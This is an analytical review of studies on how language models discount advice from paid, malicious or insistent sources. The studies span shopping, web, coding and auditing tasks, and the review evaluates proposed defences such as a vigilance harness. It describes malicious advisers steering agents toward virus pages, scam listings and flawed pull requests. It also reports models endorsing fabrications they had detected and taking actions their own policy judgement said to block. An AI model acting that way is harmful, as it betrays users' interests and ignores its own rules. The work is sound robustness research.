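With ratings alone, 83% of the high-quality claims were true, so a buyer who believed them all did well. By the used-car reasoning, buyers in equilibrium would ignore the claim, and only honestly labelled low-quality products would sell. A group of buyers who followed that reasoning with these sellers would have given up $681 of their $776.

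But the buyers did not show good judgement either, because they bought everything on sale in every condition. Lei and colleagues had given them more money than they could spend, so sellers with terrible ratings sold as much as those with excellent ratings. Ratings therefore had little chance to discipline sellers, and the experiment mainly shows how sellers respond when a guarantee is available.

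The guarantees seem to have worked without buyers enforcing them. The buyers' $1,485 equals their gain from purchases alone, and the sellers' profit includes no forfeited stakes. Unless the published totals leave out forfeited stakes, no buyer successfully challenged a false claim. Perhaps the 14 false claims carried no guarantee. In that case, a careful buyer would have refused them, since an honest seller could have offered a guarantee at no cost. Most of the buyers' extra gain, about $594, came from sellers making more high-quality products, and about $127 came from the fall in false claims.

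An earlier experiment by Mehta and colleagues, which Lei and colleagues cite, also found that guarantees reduced cheating when language models sold to human buyers. How much guarantees help seems to depend on the market. In further runs, Lei and colleagues let sellers exchange messages and began with news of higher fees, a price war or debts coming due. With ratings alone, these markets had 7 to 10 false sales per run, far fewer than the original 46. Guarantees cut that to zero or one when the news was of higher fees or debts, but only from 9.8 to 8.0 in the price war, a small difference given how much the five runs varied.

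## Paid recommendations and sponsored videos

Buyers also take advice from people who aren't the seller but who earn something if the buyer follows it. A friend may get a referral bonus for recommending a credit card, and a company may pay a video maker to praise its product. Such a speaker usually cares partly about the listener and partly about the money. Wu and colleagues tested whether language models allow for both motives. As a benchmark, they used a formula from *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) for how much a rational listener should discount advice.

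### From motives to a discount

Suppose a listener is choosing between two credit cards, DoubleCash and a rival. Each is equally likely to be the better card, and the speaker knows which one is. The better card is worth 1 to the listener and the other is worth 0. The speaker gets a bonus worth between 0 and 1 if the listener signs up for DoubleCash.

The first equation describes what the speaker wants the listener to do. For each action a,

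R_joint(a) = λ · R_L(a) + (1 − λ) · R_S(a)

Here R_L is the listener's reward, R_S is the speaker's, and λ is the speaker's benevolence, which runs from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic).

The speaker then chooses what to say by imagining a literal listener, who believes whatever it hears:

P(u) ∝ exp(β · Σₐ R_joint(a) · π(a | u))

P(u) is the probability that the speaker says u, and π(a | u) is the probability that the literal listener responds to u with action a. The number β sets how consistently the speaker picks the most rewarding words. At zero the speaker picks words at random, and at high values it almost always picks the most rewarding ones.

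The real listener is vigilant and works backwards from the words with Bayes' rule:

P(R_L | u) ∝ P(u | R_L, R_S, λ) · P(R_L)

A listener who is unsure of the speaker's bonus or benevolence averages over the possibilities. The used-car buyer needed to know how often owners of bad cars called them good. Here, the second equation gives the equivalent rate based on the speaker's motives.

Suppose λ is 0.8 for a friend and 0.2 for a stranger, β is 5, and the literal listener always takes the recommended card. A stranger who would earn the full bonus recommends DoubleCash 99% of the time when it is the better card. When the rival is better, the stranger still recommends DoubleCash 95% of the time, because doing so yields a joint reward of 0.8 and telling the truth yields 0.2. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.04. A friend with the same bonus recommends DoubleCash just 5% of the time when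 the rival is better, for a ratio of about 21.

| Speaker's bonus | Chance DoubleCash is better, if a friend recommends it | The same, if a stranger does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.51 |

The bonus lowers trust in the stranger even though it has nothing to do with the card's quality. Oktar and colleagues compare this to seeing water on a window and then learning that the sprinkler was on. Rain becomes less likely because the sprinkler explains the water. A bonus likewise explains a stranger's recommendation, but it explains little of a friend's, because a friend would rarely mislead the listener to earn it. If λ is zero, the likelihood ratio is one and the listener ignores the speaker, as the buyer ignores a car seller who cares only about the sale.

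### A speaker who expects to be believed

The speaker in this model behaves like a level-1 sender, who expects to be believed. A sender in equilibrium would instead allow for the listener discounting what it says.

With two cards, this makes only a modest difference. In the most informative equilibrium, a speaker who never made mistakes would tell the truth unless the bonus outweighed their concern for the listener. The listener would therefore ignore the stranger whenever there was a bonus and believe everyone else completely. The unpaid stranger would get full trust instead of 0.73, which is below 1 only because β allows for mistakes by a mildly concerned speaker.

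The difference is larger when a speaker can exaggerate, as the roofer could. A vigilant homeowner can work out the truth from a roofer who expects to be believed, but gets only a few vague messages in equilibrium, when the roofer anticipates suspicion. The formula therefore suits speakers who haven't adapted to suspicion. Advertisers have had a long time to adapt, so the formula may discount their claims too little.

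### How closely people follow the formula

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths tested the formula on 626 people in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025). Each person judged 16 combinations of four speakers and four incentives in one of three settings (credit cards, houses or medicines). After the researchers fitted three parameters to the answers, the correlations between the formula's predictions and people's average judgements ranged from 0.94 to 0.99.

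A much cruder rule subtracts the bonus from the speaker's benevolence, without any reasoning about why the speaker said anything. It explained 31.9% of the variation in individual answers, about the same as the formula's 31.7%.

To separate the two, the researchers ran a second experiment with 555 people in which the listener also benefited from the speaker's gain. In the credit-card setting, for example, they split the referral bonus. A large bonus should now increase trust, and it did. The formula's correlation with people's judgements was 0.96 in all three settings, while the subtraction rule's ranged from −0.21 to −0.59.

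People sometimes distrusted recommendations more than the formula allows. In the 2024 paper's smaller experiment, ratings of a card that a stranger recommended fell below neutral. In the two-card example, even a purely selfish speaker's recommendation leaves the listener's belief at the prior, not below it. The extra distrust would make sense if card issuers paid bigger bonuses for selling worse cards, but neither the example nor the paper's simulations include this assumption.

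### Advice and secretly observed answers

In their first experiment, Wu and colleagues tested whether models treat advice differently from information that nobody meant to pass on. Two players looked at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimated how many more were blue than yellow. The second player had harder pictures with the same answers. After making a first guess, this player either received advice from the first player or "spied" the first player's actual answer. The second player could then revise the guess. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles.

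Both models moved further towards spied answers than towards advice. They also moved further when the players shared the reward than when only the more accurate player was paid. People show both patterns, though the models were more sensitive than people to the reward scheme.

When Wu and colleagues asked the models to reason in writing before answering, the models moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number in three of four cases. People moved 34% of the way for advice and 37% for spied answers. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that written reasoning can increase trust too much. But the models' first guesses were right only 18% to 44% of the time, and the other player had seen an easier picture, so a large move towards a spied answer may have been correct. A competitor giving advice, however, gains by misleading, so in equilibrium the advice should have no effect. The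 best response to advice depends on how often the other player, a copy of the same model, lied, and the comparison with spied answers doesn't measure that.

### Sixteen speakers and one product

The second experiment tested ten models in the three settings that Oktar and colleagues had used with people. In one, a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommends a credit card and earns $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the listener signs up. In another, a drug company pays a doctor up to $10,000. In the third, an estate agent earns a commission of 1% to 20%.

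For each combination, the models rated the product from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, they rated how much each speaker cared about the listener and how much each payment would matter to the speaker. Wu and colleagues put these two ratings into the formula and correlated its predictions with the product ratings. The correlation averaged 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. For the three smallest models, it was between 0.29 and 0.61.

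DeepSeek-R1's average combines two very different results. Sometimes the model was the listener, and sometimes it was advising a user who had heard the recommendation:

| Model | Correlation as the listener | Correlation as a user's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.79 | −0.14 |
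| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| o1 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The right-hand column matters more for a shopping assistant. Wu and colleagues interpret DeepSeek-R1's −0.14 as complete insensitivity to trustworthiness and incentives. Yet in that role its product ratings still correlated at 0.45 with people's. The problem seems to lie largely in the benchmark. When the researchers fed DeepSeek-R1's ratings of the speakers and payments into the formula, the result correlated with people's judgements at only 0.16, compared with 0.82 when the model was the listener. The model may have differed from people more in how it rated the speakers than in how it discounted their claims.

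A model could score high in these settings without reasoning about why the speaker is talking, because the settings used only separate rewards, where the subtraction rule also does well. Testing the models on the shared-bonus version would show whether they trust a speaker more when the speaker's gain is good news for the listener.

### Three hundred sponsored videos

In their third experiment, Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and had GPT-4o replace the brand names with general descriptions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B read each transcript with the video's title and the channel's description. They rated the product, the value of the deal to the channel and how much the channel cared about its viewers.

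The correlation with the formula was below 0.2 in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, and averaged 0.06. The researchers then added a sentence telling the models to consider why the channel was recommending the product and to pay attention to its intentions and incentives. The average correlation rose to 0.18 and the highest to 0.31. Eight of the 12 increases were statistically significant. Two other reminders, one about the speaker's goals and one about possible bias, helped GPT-4o less on average.

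Wu and colleagues don't report whether the reminder lowered the product ratings, so it may have made the models more consistent without making them less trusting. They also added the reminder to the questions about the channel and the deal, so the benchmark may have changed along with the answers.

Longer transcripts gave worse results, even with the reminder. Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra material distracts the models from the speaker's motives. They compared the shortest and longest quarters of the transcripts in 12 pairs of correlations, but four of these pairs include values that are zero to about 15 decimal places. Real ratings almost never produce such a value. It usually means that one of the two sets of numbers didn't vary, which makes the correlation meaningless. In the other eight pairs, the shorter transcripts always did better, with an average correlation of 0.24 compared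 with 0.05 for the longer ones.

Besides distraction, another possible reason is that a longer advertisement can say more about the product. A sensible listener would let those details affect the rating, but the formula uses only the speaker's motives, so this would count as a failure.

The correlation may also have fallen from the second experiment to the third because the speakers were more alike. The earlier speakers ranged from an unpaid romantic partner to a stranger earning $1,000, whereas every speaker in the videos was a YouTuber with a sponsor. Suppose a model's ratings rise by half a point for each point on the benchmark, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 10 points. The correlation is 0.71 if the benchmark's standard deviation across speakers is 20 points, but 0.10 if it is 2 points, even though the model weighs motives the same way in both cases.

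The models also rated all 16 speakers in a single conversation, where only the speaker and the payment changed between questions, but they rated each video separately. An assistant that reads one advertisement has no such contrasts to draw its attention to the payment.

### A perfect score for a credulous listener

A correlation ignores the overall level of trust, so a high score can hide serious mistakes. For instance, two listeners could rank four speakers from the two-card example correctly but badly misjudge how much to trust them. The first gives each recommendation a credence of 0.8 plus a fifth of the rational figure, and the second gives it only a fifth of the rational figure.

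| Who recommends DoubleCash | Rational listener | Credulous listener | Suspicious listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, no bonus | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Friend, full bonus | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Stranger, no bonus | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Stranger, full bonus | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The credulous and suspicious listeners both have a correlation of exactly 1 with the rational listener. Now suppose that signing up for DoubleCash gains the listener 25 if it is the better card and loses 75 if it is not, so the listener should sign up only if the chance that it is better is at least 0.75. The rational listener follows only the friend's recommendation. The credulous one follows everybody's, and loses 24 on average each time a stranger with the full bonus recommends the card. The suspicious one rejects even the friend's and forgoes an average gain of more than 20.

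The benchmark relies on each model's own ratings, so it can miss naivety in those ratings. If a model rates the stranger as benevolent as the friend, the formula puts the chance at 0.95, and a model that gives that answer gets a perfect score. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the high scores as internal consistency. They also compare the models with people, and GPT-4o's correlation is 0.94, but that comparison can also miss a model that is too trusting overall.

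Subtracting the benchmark from the published ratings wouldn't measure the gap, because the models rated products on a scale from "much worse than alternatives" to "much better", and a rating of 70 on that scale doesn't mean a 70% probability. To measure the gap, a researcher would have to ask the models for a probability and decide independently how benevolent each speaker was.

### How large is the discount?

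Another way to measure how much a model discounts paid recommendations is to label options as sponsored at random and count how often its choice changes. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed shopping agents a page of eight products, shuffled their positions, and attached a "Sponsored" tag to some of them at random. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, the tag lowered the rate to 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0% with GPT-4.1 and 7.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

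By their estimates, the tag reduced a product's chance of being chosen about as much as a price increase of 9%, 17% and 13% respectively. Position often had a much larger effect, and sponsored products usually get a better position. If sponsorship also moved the product from the bottom row to the top, its 10% share would rise to about 25% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 11% with Gemini. An agent can therefore penalize the tag and still buy more of the products that advertisers pay to promote.

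An "Overall Pick" tag, the platform's endorsement, raised the same 10% to 24.3%, 19.9% and 42.6%. Whether this trust is excessive depends on how platforms award the tag, and a platform that earns commissions may have its own reasons for its choice. The experiment measures how much each tag influences the agents but gives no rational benchmark for comparison. In a real shop, how much a "Sponsored" tag should count against a product depends on how much worse sponsored products are than others with the same price and ratings.

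The agents also responded to unlabeled sales copy. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description and told it not to invent features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent, though three-quarters of the individual rewrites had no significant effect. Some of the gain may have come from clearer descriptions of real features, and responding to those would not be credulous.

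### Newer evidence

Wu and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. *Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and describes a different task, in which tutors with various motives recommend translations. But its baseline correlations with a rational benchmark match those of Wu and colleagues to three decimal places for all ten models, as do its figures for GPT-4o and Claude on realistic material. Different tasks are very unlikely to produce identical numbers, so the baselines are not independent evidence. The paper also reports that a prompt about the tutor's motives raises the correlation to 0.94, but the improvement over these baselines is hard to interpret.

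An auditing experiment from October 2026 is more useful because it has a benchmark for how much to trust the sender. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026), models from four families, in twelve settings, played an auditor estimating a figure in a company's accounts. Somebody then told the auditor, without new evidence, that the estimate was too high or too low. Under auditing standards, an unsupported objection from the client carries no weight, so the auditor should not change the estimate.

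The client's chief financial officer changed the models' estimates in only a few settings. When the officer also hinted at a job, the models revised their estimates less and described the offer as a threat to their independence. Colleagues and a reviewer from another firm with no stake in the answer did change the estimates. These models therefore discounted an interested party almost completely, at least in a profession whose rules single out that party.

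In game theory, ignoring a claim entirely is not always the right response. In every case, the company had recorded a lower figure than the audit team expected, so a finance chief who says the auditor's estimate is too low is arguing against the company's own accounts. A claim that goes against the speaker's interest deserves some weight, but auditing standards give the finance chief's claim no weight, whether it is that the estimate is too low or too high.

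Research on false evidence supports the idea that models are less vigilant when the context is richer. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports more than a million trials with six models. The models reliably detected fabricated statistics shown in isolation, but treated them as valid when they had to combine several sources that disagreed. Sometimes they identified the fabrication in their written reasoning and endorsed the source anyway. Robinson and colleagues similarly found that models could recognise a malicious adviser and still follow its advice, but *Trust, but Don't Verify* tests whether models check what a source says, not whether they consider its motives.

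## Malicious advice during web, shopping and coding tasks

In most of their tests, Wu, Liu and colleagues told the models what each speaker stood to gain. An agent that receives advice in the middle of a task often doesn't know what the adviser stands to gain, and it can install a virus or waste its user's money by mistake. Robinson and colleagues tested six models in this position: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

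In the web task, the agent follows links from site to site to find a safe download of a video game. It fails if it reaches a virus page or uses four times as many moves as the shortest route. In the shopping task, it chooses among four real listings for the same kind of item, one of which is a scam. In the coding task, it chooses among four pull requests (proposed changes to a program), only one of which properly fixes a security flaw. The agent can read the code but can't run it.

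A separate model, GPT-5, wrote a sentence or two of advice before each of the agent's decisions. It received the same input as the agent, plus the right answer. The helpful adviser argued for the best option, and the malicious adviser argued against it or for a bad option. In one shopping task, the malicious adviser praised a 1969 Camaro convertible for costing half as much as its rivals, while the helpful adviser cited the same low price as a reason for caution.

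There were only four web tasks, ten shopping tasks and ten coding tasks, so each web task counts for 25 points of a model's web score. The averages are more reliable than the results for any one model.

### How many advisers have to be helpful?

Malicious advice lowered every model's success in every kind of task. On average, it lowered success by 40.6 percentage points, while helpful advice raised it by 19.9 points. Models that did well without advice were not reliably better at resisting malicious advice.

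| Task | Success alone | With malicious advice | With helpful advice | Share of advisers who must be helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 79% | 29% | 83% | 92% |
| Shopping | 68% | 22% | 92% | 66% |
| Coding | 67% | 41% | 98% | 45% |
| Average | 71% | 31% | 91% | 67% |

With malicious advice, the models chose the best deal slightly less often than they would have by picking one of the four at random.

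Success alone is the no-message payoff, which the models need to match only on average across all their advisers. Robinson and colleagues don't calculate what share of advisers would have to be helpful for that, but their results imply an answer. If a share s of advisers is helpful, following advice as the models did is as good as ignoring it when

91.1s + 30.6(1 − s) = 71.2

so s = 40.6/60.5, or about 67%. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to each task.

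Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, derive an equivalent threshold for deciding whether a model should consult others. The minimum trust in the advice is δ/(ρ + δ − κ), where κ is the model's accuracy alone, ρ is its accuracy with good advice and δ is how much accuracy it loses from bad advice. The averages above again give 0.67. The threshold rises with κ, so a model that is more accurate alone needs more trustworthy advisers.

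The threshold varies widely between models. Gemini lost 28 points to malicious advice and gained 26 from helpful advice, so it breaks even when 52% of advisers are helpful. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 42 points and gained 3, so it breaks even at 93%. The average gives the four web tasks as much weight as the ten shopping tasks, and counting each of the 24 tasks equally lowers the threshold to about 62%.

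The agents could not know whether their advisers met any of these thresholds. They were told only that they would receive a recommendation describing what "another player" thought they should do, with nothing about the adviser's motives or accuracy. That wording may have suggested somebody with the same goal. If 95% of the advisers an agent meets are helpful, an agent that follows advice as these models did would succeed 88% of the time, 17 percentage points more than if it worked alone.

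With equal numbers of helpful and malicious advisers, the models would succeed 61% of the time, 10 percentage points less often than if they ignored all advice. They would therefore be credulous towards that mixture by the best-response standard. Whether they are credulous in ordinary use depends on the mix of advisers they encounter.

A malicious adviser does the most harm to an agent that believes it is helpful. An agent that knew its adviser was malicious might even have gained from the advice. The malicious coding adviser was instructed to argue against the best pull request, and it began one message by telling the agent not to merge B, which was the best one.

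### Is the fault trust or judgement?

Robinson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the suggested action from −1 (works against the goal) to 1 (best possible). The malicious adviser's suggestions averaged −0.47 and the helpful adviser's +0.54, and all six models rated the helpful suggestions higher. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models can judge advice but trust it naively, and suggest that training that rewards models for satisfying users may be the cause.

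These averages are also consistent with errors of judgement. If every rating had been either −1 or 1, an average of −0.47 would mean that the models rated about a quarter of the harmful suggestions as ideal. Claude's average for harmful suggestions was closer to zero, at −0.17. The published averages don't show how often a model took an action that it had just rated below zero, which would be the most direct evidence of misplaced trust.

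Even then, following the adviser might be reasonable if the model rated the action without considering that someone had recommended it. A homeowner who sees nothing wrong with a roof may still be right to believe a good roofer who says it needs work.

In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found evidence that models often don't evaluate suggestions. They added a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user to tasks from six existing benchmarks, then had a judge model classify the cases in which agents went along with it. For all five agents tested, the judge classified most of these cases (54% to 89%, depending on the agent) as accepting the suggestion as fact without evaluating it.

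But models can also fail to act on their judgement when nobody is advising them. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models a task, a set of policy rules and some tools. The models sometimes correctly judged that the rules should block an action and still preferred to take it. The researchers then altered the models' internal activity to push their judgements towards blocking. This shifted the models' choice of action at most 4% as much as an equally large change aimed directly at that choice. Some of the loss that Robinson and colleagues attribute to trust may therefore come from a weak link between what a model judges and what it does.

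### What if the agent knows how reliable the adviser is?

Telling a model how reliable an adviser is should remove the excuse that it didn't know. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, did this with multiple-choice questions that have four possible answers. Suppose a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. Its suggestion then has a likelihood ratio of

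r ÷ ((1 − r)/3) = 3r/(1 − r)

At 25% accuracy the ratio is one, so the model should ignore the suggestion. Below that, the suggestion should make the answer less likely.

Two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, moved towards the suggested answer on average even when the prompt said that the source was never right. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about 360, but it multiplied them by about 4 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. When the suggestion came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the odds still rose by about 55%. Both models moved away from an answer when a professor said it was wrong, but they failed to treat a bad source's support for an answer as evidence against it.

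Larger models do much better when given explicit information, according to *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026). The paper uses 324 scenarios that spell out how a partner performs, what feedback the model will see and what each choice costs. The model makes three decisions in each scenario, such as whether to delegate work or check it. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice for all three decisions in 314 of the scenarios.

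The other six models often bought too much protection. In 32 scenarios, no available test was worth its price, but Gemini 3.8 Flash bought a test in 26 of them and Claude Sonnet 5 did in 29. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced their expected losses by only 0.046.

These results suggest that missing information explains part of the excess trust in strong models. How large a part is unclear, because Chu and Huang's partners were mostly fallible rather than malicious, and Qwen3.8-27B was the only model that both studies tested.

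### A running estimate of trust

Robinson and colleagues propose a remedy that they call a vigilance harness. It keeps the adviser's arguments away from the reasoning that evaluates the options. For each decision, it queries the model three times in separate conversations:

1. The first query reads the advice and reduces it to one action, such as visiting a particular page.
2. The second rates that action from −1 to 1 without seeing the advice. Call this rating v.
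3. The third picks the action the model would take by itself, without seeing the advice or the rating.

The harness also keeps an estimate of the adviser's helpfulness, λ, which starts at 0.5. It treats (1 + v)/2 as the likelihood of the rating if the adviser is helpful and (1 − v)/2 as the likelihood if the adviser is malicious. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior p, and the harness moves part of the way towards it:

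p = (1 + v)λ / [(1 + v)λ + (1 − v)(1 − λ)]

new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (p − λ)

Suppose the first suggestion gets a rating of −0.5. The two likelihoods are 0.25 and 0.75, so p is 0.25. The harness moves trust a quarter of the way from 0.5 to 0.25, which lowers it to 0.4375.

Finally, if the adviser and the model choose different actions, the harness follows the adviser only if λ is greater than τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone.

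This last comparison makes sense if helpful advisers are always right and malicious ones always wrong. When the adviser and the model disagree, either the adviser is malicious and the model is right, which has probability τ(1 − λ), or the adviser is helpful and the model is mistaken, which has probability (1 − τ)λ. These are the only cases with two options, so the adviser's choice is more likely to be right exactly when λ exceeds τ. The same holds with four options if mistakes are equally likely to fall on any wrong option.

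### Why the remedy mostly ignores the adviser

The harness rarely follows an adviser, because its trust in the adviser, λ, starts at 0.5 and the models succeed alone about 71% of the time. After one suggestion with rating v, λ is 0.5 + v²/4 if v is positive and 0.5 − v²/4 if v is negative, so it lies between 0.25 and 0.75. If a model is right two-thirds of the time alone, it would have to rate a suggestion above 0.82 for the harness to follow it. If the harness moved λ all the way to the Bayesian posterior, a rating above 0.33 would be enough.

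In the shopping task, the models rated helpful suggestions 0.65 on average, which raises λ only to 0.60. In the coding task, the average was 0.92, which raises λ to 0.71. Consistent with this, helpful advice improved results more in coding. With it, the harness succeeded in 83% of coding tasks, compared with 67% for the models alone, and in 72% of shopping tasks, compared with 68%. On its own, Qwen succeeded in 80% of shopping tasks, so no single suggestion could have earned enough trust to change its choice.

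Robinson and colleagues also tried fixed values of τ, which show how the harness behaves in the two tasks that need only one decision:

| Value of τ | Coding: malicious / helpful advice | Shopping: malicious / helpful advice | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | always follows the adviser |
| 0.5 | 55% / 100% | 58% / 93% | follows suggestions rated above zero |
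| 0.8 | 67% / 68% | 67% / 70% | always ignores the adviser |

With equal numbers of helpful and malicious advisers, the middle setting would succeed in 78% of coding tasks and 76% of shopping tasks, compared with 67% and 68% for the models alone. In these two tasks, the models' own ratings were good enough to make advice worth reading, which supports the view that the models judged advice better than they acted on it.

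The middle setting did badly on the web, where success was 46% with malicious advice and 33% with helpful advice. The models rated even the helpful adviser's links at 0.05 on average, so the adviser gained almost no trust by giving good advice. Switching between the adviser's route and the agent's own may also have wasted moves.

### The harness compared with a warning

Robinson and colleagues also tried a much simpler remedy. They told the agent that the recommendation might be helpful or manipulative and that it should follow the advice only if it believed it was correct. When the advice was malicious, this warning raised success by 18.1 points, while the harness raised it by 36.4. When the advice was helpful, the warning lowered success by 15.6 points and the harness by 17.2.

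Under malicious advice, the warning raised success by 28.3 points in the shopping task and 25.0 points in the web task, but by only 0.8 points in the coding task. In a further test on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, the warning worked better than the harness under malicious advice. The harness depends on the models' ratings of suggestions, and the models rated bad suggestions less harshly in Sokoban.

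The better choice depends on how many advisers are helpful. These success rates combine the averages for the three main tasks:

| Share of helpful advisers | Ignore all advice | Follow as the models did | Add the warning | Use the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.2% | 30.6% | 48.7% | 66.9% |
| 50% | 71.2% | 60.9% | 62.1% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 71.2% | 69.9% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| 80% | 71.2% | 79.0% | 70.1% | 72.5% |
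| 100% | 71.2% | 91.1% | 75.5% | 73.9% |

On average, the harness performs best only when between about 61% and 68% of advisers are helpful, and then by less than half a point. With fewer helpful advisers, ignoring them all works better and needs one query instead of three. With more, the models do better without protection. The harness is more useful in coding, where it would succeed 73% of the time with equal numbers of helpful and malicious advisers, 7 points more than the models alone.

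The results with the warning are also the best evidence that the models made a mistake. A warned agent knows that the advice may be manipulative, so it can no longer assume that the adviser shares its goal. If it has no reason to think a helpful adviser more or less likely than a malicious one, it should keep its own choice unless the adviser's argument is sound. Yet with equal numbers of helpful and malicious advisers, warned models would succeed only 62% of the time, 9 points below their success rate when they ignore advice.

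### Checking advice against results

The harness gets no feedback on whether the advice was right. Its only evidence about the adviser is the model's assessment of each suggestion, so an adviser earns trust by recommending what the model already rates as good. This works badly when the adviser has information the model lacks, which is when advice is most valuable.

In a longer task, a malicious adviser could also exploit the running estimate by starting with good suggestions. Two suggestions rated 1 raise λ from 0.5 to 0.875. If the third is rated −0.5, λ falls only to 0.83, which is still above the typical τ of 0.71. The harness would then follow a suggestion that the model had just rated harmful. The selfish car dealer uses the same tactic when admitting to one bad car in order to sell three more.

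Feng and colleagues' system, BaRe-Mem, learns from verified outcomes instead. After each question, it records whether the model and its six advisers were right and estimates how reliable each is on similar questions. It gives more weight to the better advisers and consults them only if it predicts that doing so will work better than using the model alone.

The researchers replaced a growing share of the advisers' answers with fluent but wrong ones. These are the results for Qwen3-14B on the harder set of questions:

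| Share of answers replaced | Alone | With all advice | With BaRe-Mem | How often BaRe-Mem consults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5% | 69.8% | 76.1% | 90% |
| 25% | 66.5% | 65.6% | 72.8% | 83% |
| 50% | 66.5% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 76% |
| 75% | 66.5% | 55.2% | 69.9% | 61% |
| 100% | 66.5% | 50.6% | 68.6% | 21% |

Without BaRe-Mem, advice became harmful once roughly a fifth of the answers were misleading. With it, the model stayed above its no-message payoff throughout and gained much more from good advisers than the vigilance harness allows. Accuracy improved clearly after verified outcomes for fewer than 1% of questions, or about 170. *Learning to Trust* (2025) reports similar results from simulations, in which agents that updated their beliefs about an adviser's quality did about as well as agents that knew it from the start.

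An agent that meets an adviser only once has no such record, but it may be able to test the advice. In the coding part of *XYEval*, agents could run tests while repairing real software. The wrong suggestions lowered success on one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, by 9% to 21% of its original level. Malicious advice lowered success by 39% in the coding task where agents couldn't run the code, although the models, tasks and advisers also differed.

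Even when Wu, Li and colleagues instructed agents to follow the wrong suggestion every time, the agents still solved 50% to 61% of the problems, because running tests let them correct themselves. A general warning about misleading suggestions helped much less on this benchmark. Of the three models that received it, one did no better and the other two recovered less than a third of their losses.

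## Users who insist that the model is wrong

A user who tells a model to change its answer may be correcting a mistake or trying to cause one. A model that always gives in or always refuses will get one of these cases wrong. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well seven language models distinguish the two kinds of user.

A user's claim to be an expert can be treated as cheap talk, which gives the model little information if the user may want to mislead it. The model can still judge the proposed answer by working through the question again. This suggests a rule that can be tested, which is that an appeal to authority that the model can't check should change neither how well it distinguishes users who are right from users who are wrong nor how readily it concedes.

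### Judgement and reluctance

The rule needs a separate measure for each of these, and signal detection theory provides them. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) explains the theory with the example of a doctor looking for cancer in a blurred x-ray. One doctor may find more tumours than another by having better eyesight, or only by being more willing to diagnose cancer.

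Suppose each challenge leaves the model with some degree of conviction that the user is right. Conviction varies from case to case along a bell curve, and the curve sits higher when the user really is right. The model concedes if its conviction exceeds a threshold. Let H be the share of right users it concedes to, and F the share of wrong users. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

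The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves. Bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c means that the model concedes readily.

A model that concedes to 84% of users who are right and 16% of those who are wrong has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If it becomes more reluctant to concede but no better at judging who is right, those shares might fall to 50% and 2%. Its c is then 1, and its d′ is still about 2. A researcher who counted only concessions to users who were wrong would see a large improvement. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) found across 60 models that newer ones give in less often. Giving in was always a fault in those tests, so they can't show whether newer models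 also reject more valid corrections.

### Seven models under pressure

Basta and colleagues asked each model about 1,860 questions in law, health, business, computing, science and mathematics. They kept only questions that the model answered the same way four times, up to 150 that it got right and 150 that it got wrong. A scripted user then pushed for a different answer, which was wrong in the first group and right in the second.

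The user disagreed, repeated the demand, cited a textbook or claimed expertise ("I'm a board-certified specialist in this exact area"), but never gave an argument. Users who were right and users who were wrong used the same wording, except for the textbooks' names.

| Model | Authority: concedes to wrong / right users | d′ | c | Textbook: concedes to wrong / right users | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
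| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 5% / 56% | 1.72 | 0.73 | 14% / 70% | 1.58 | 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7% / 61% | 1.75 | 0.60 | 14% / 67% | 1.50 | 0.32 |
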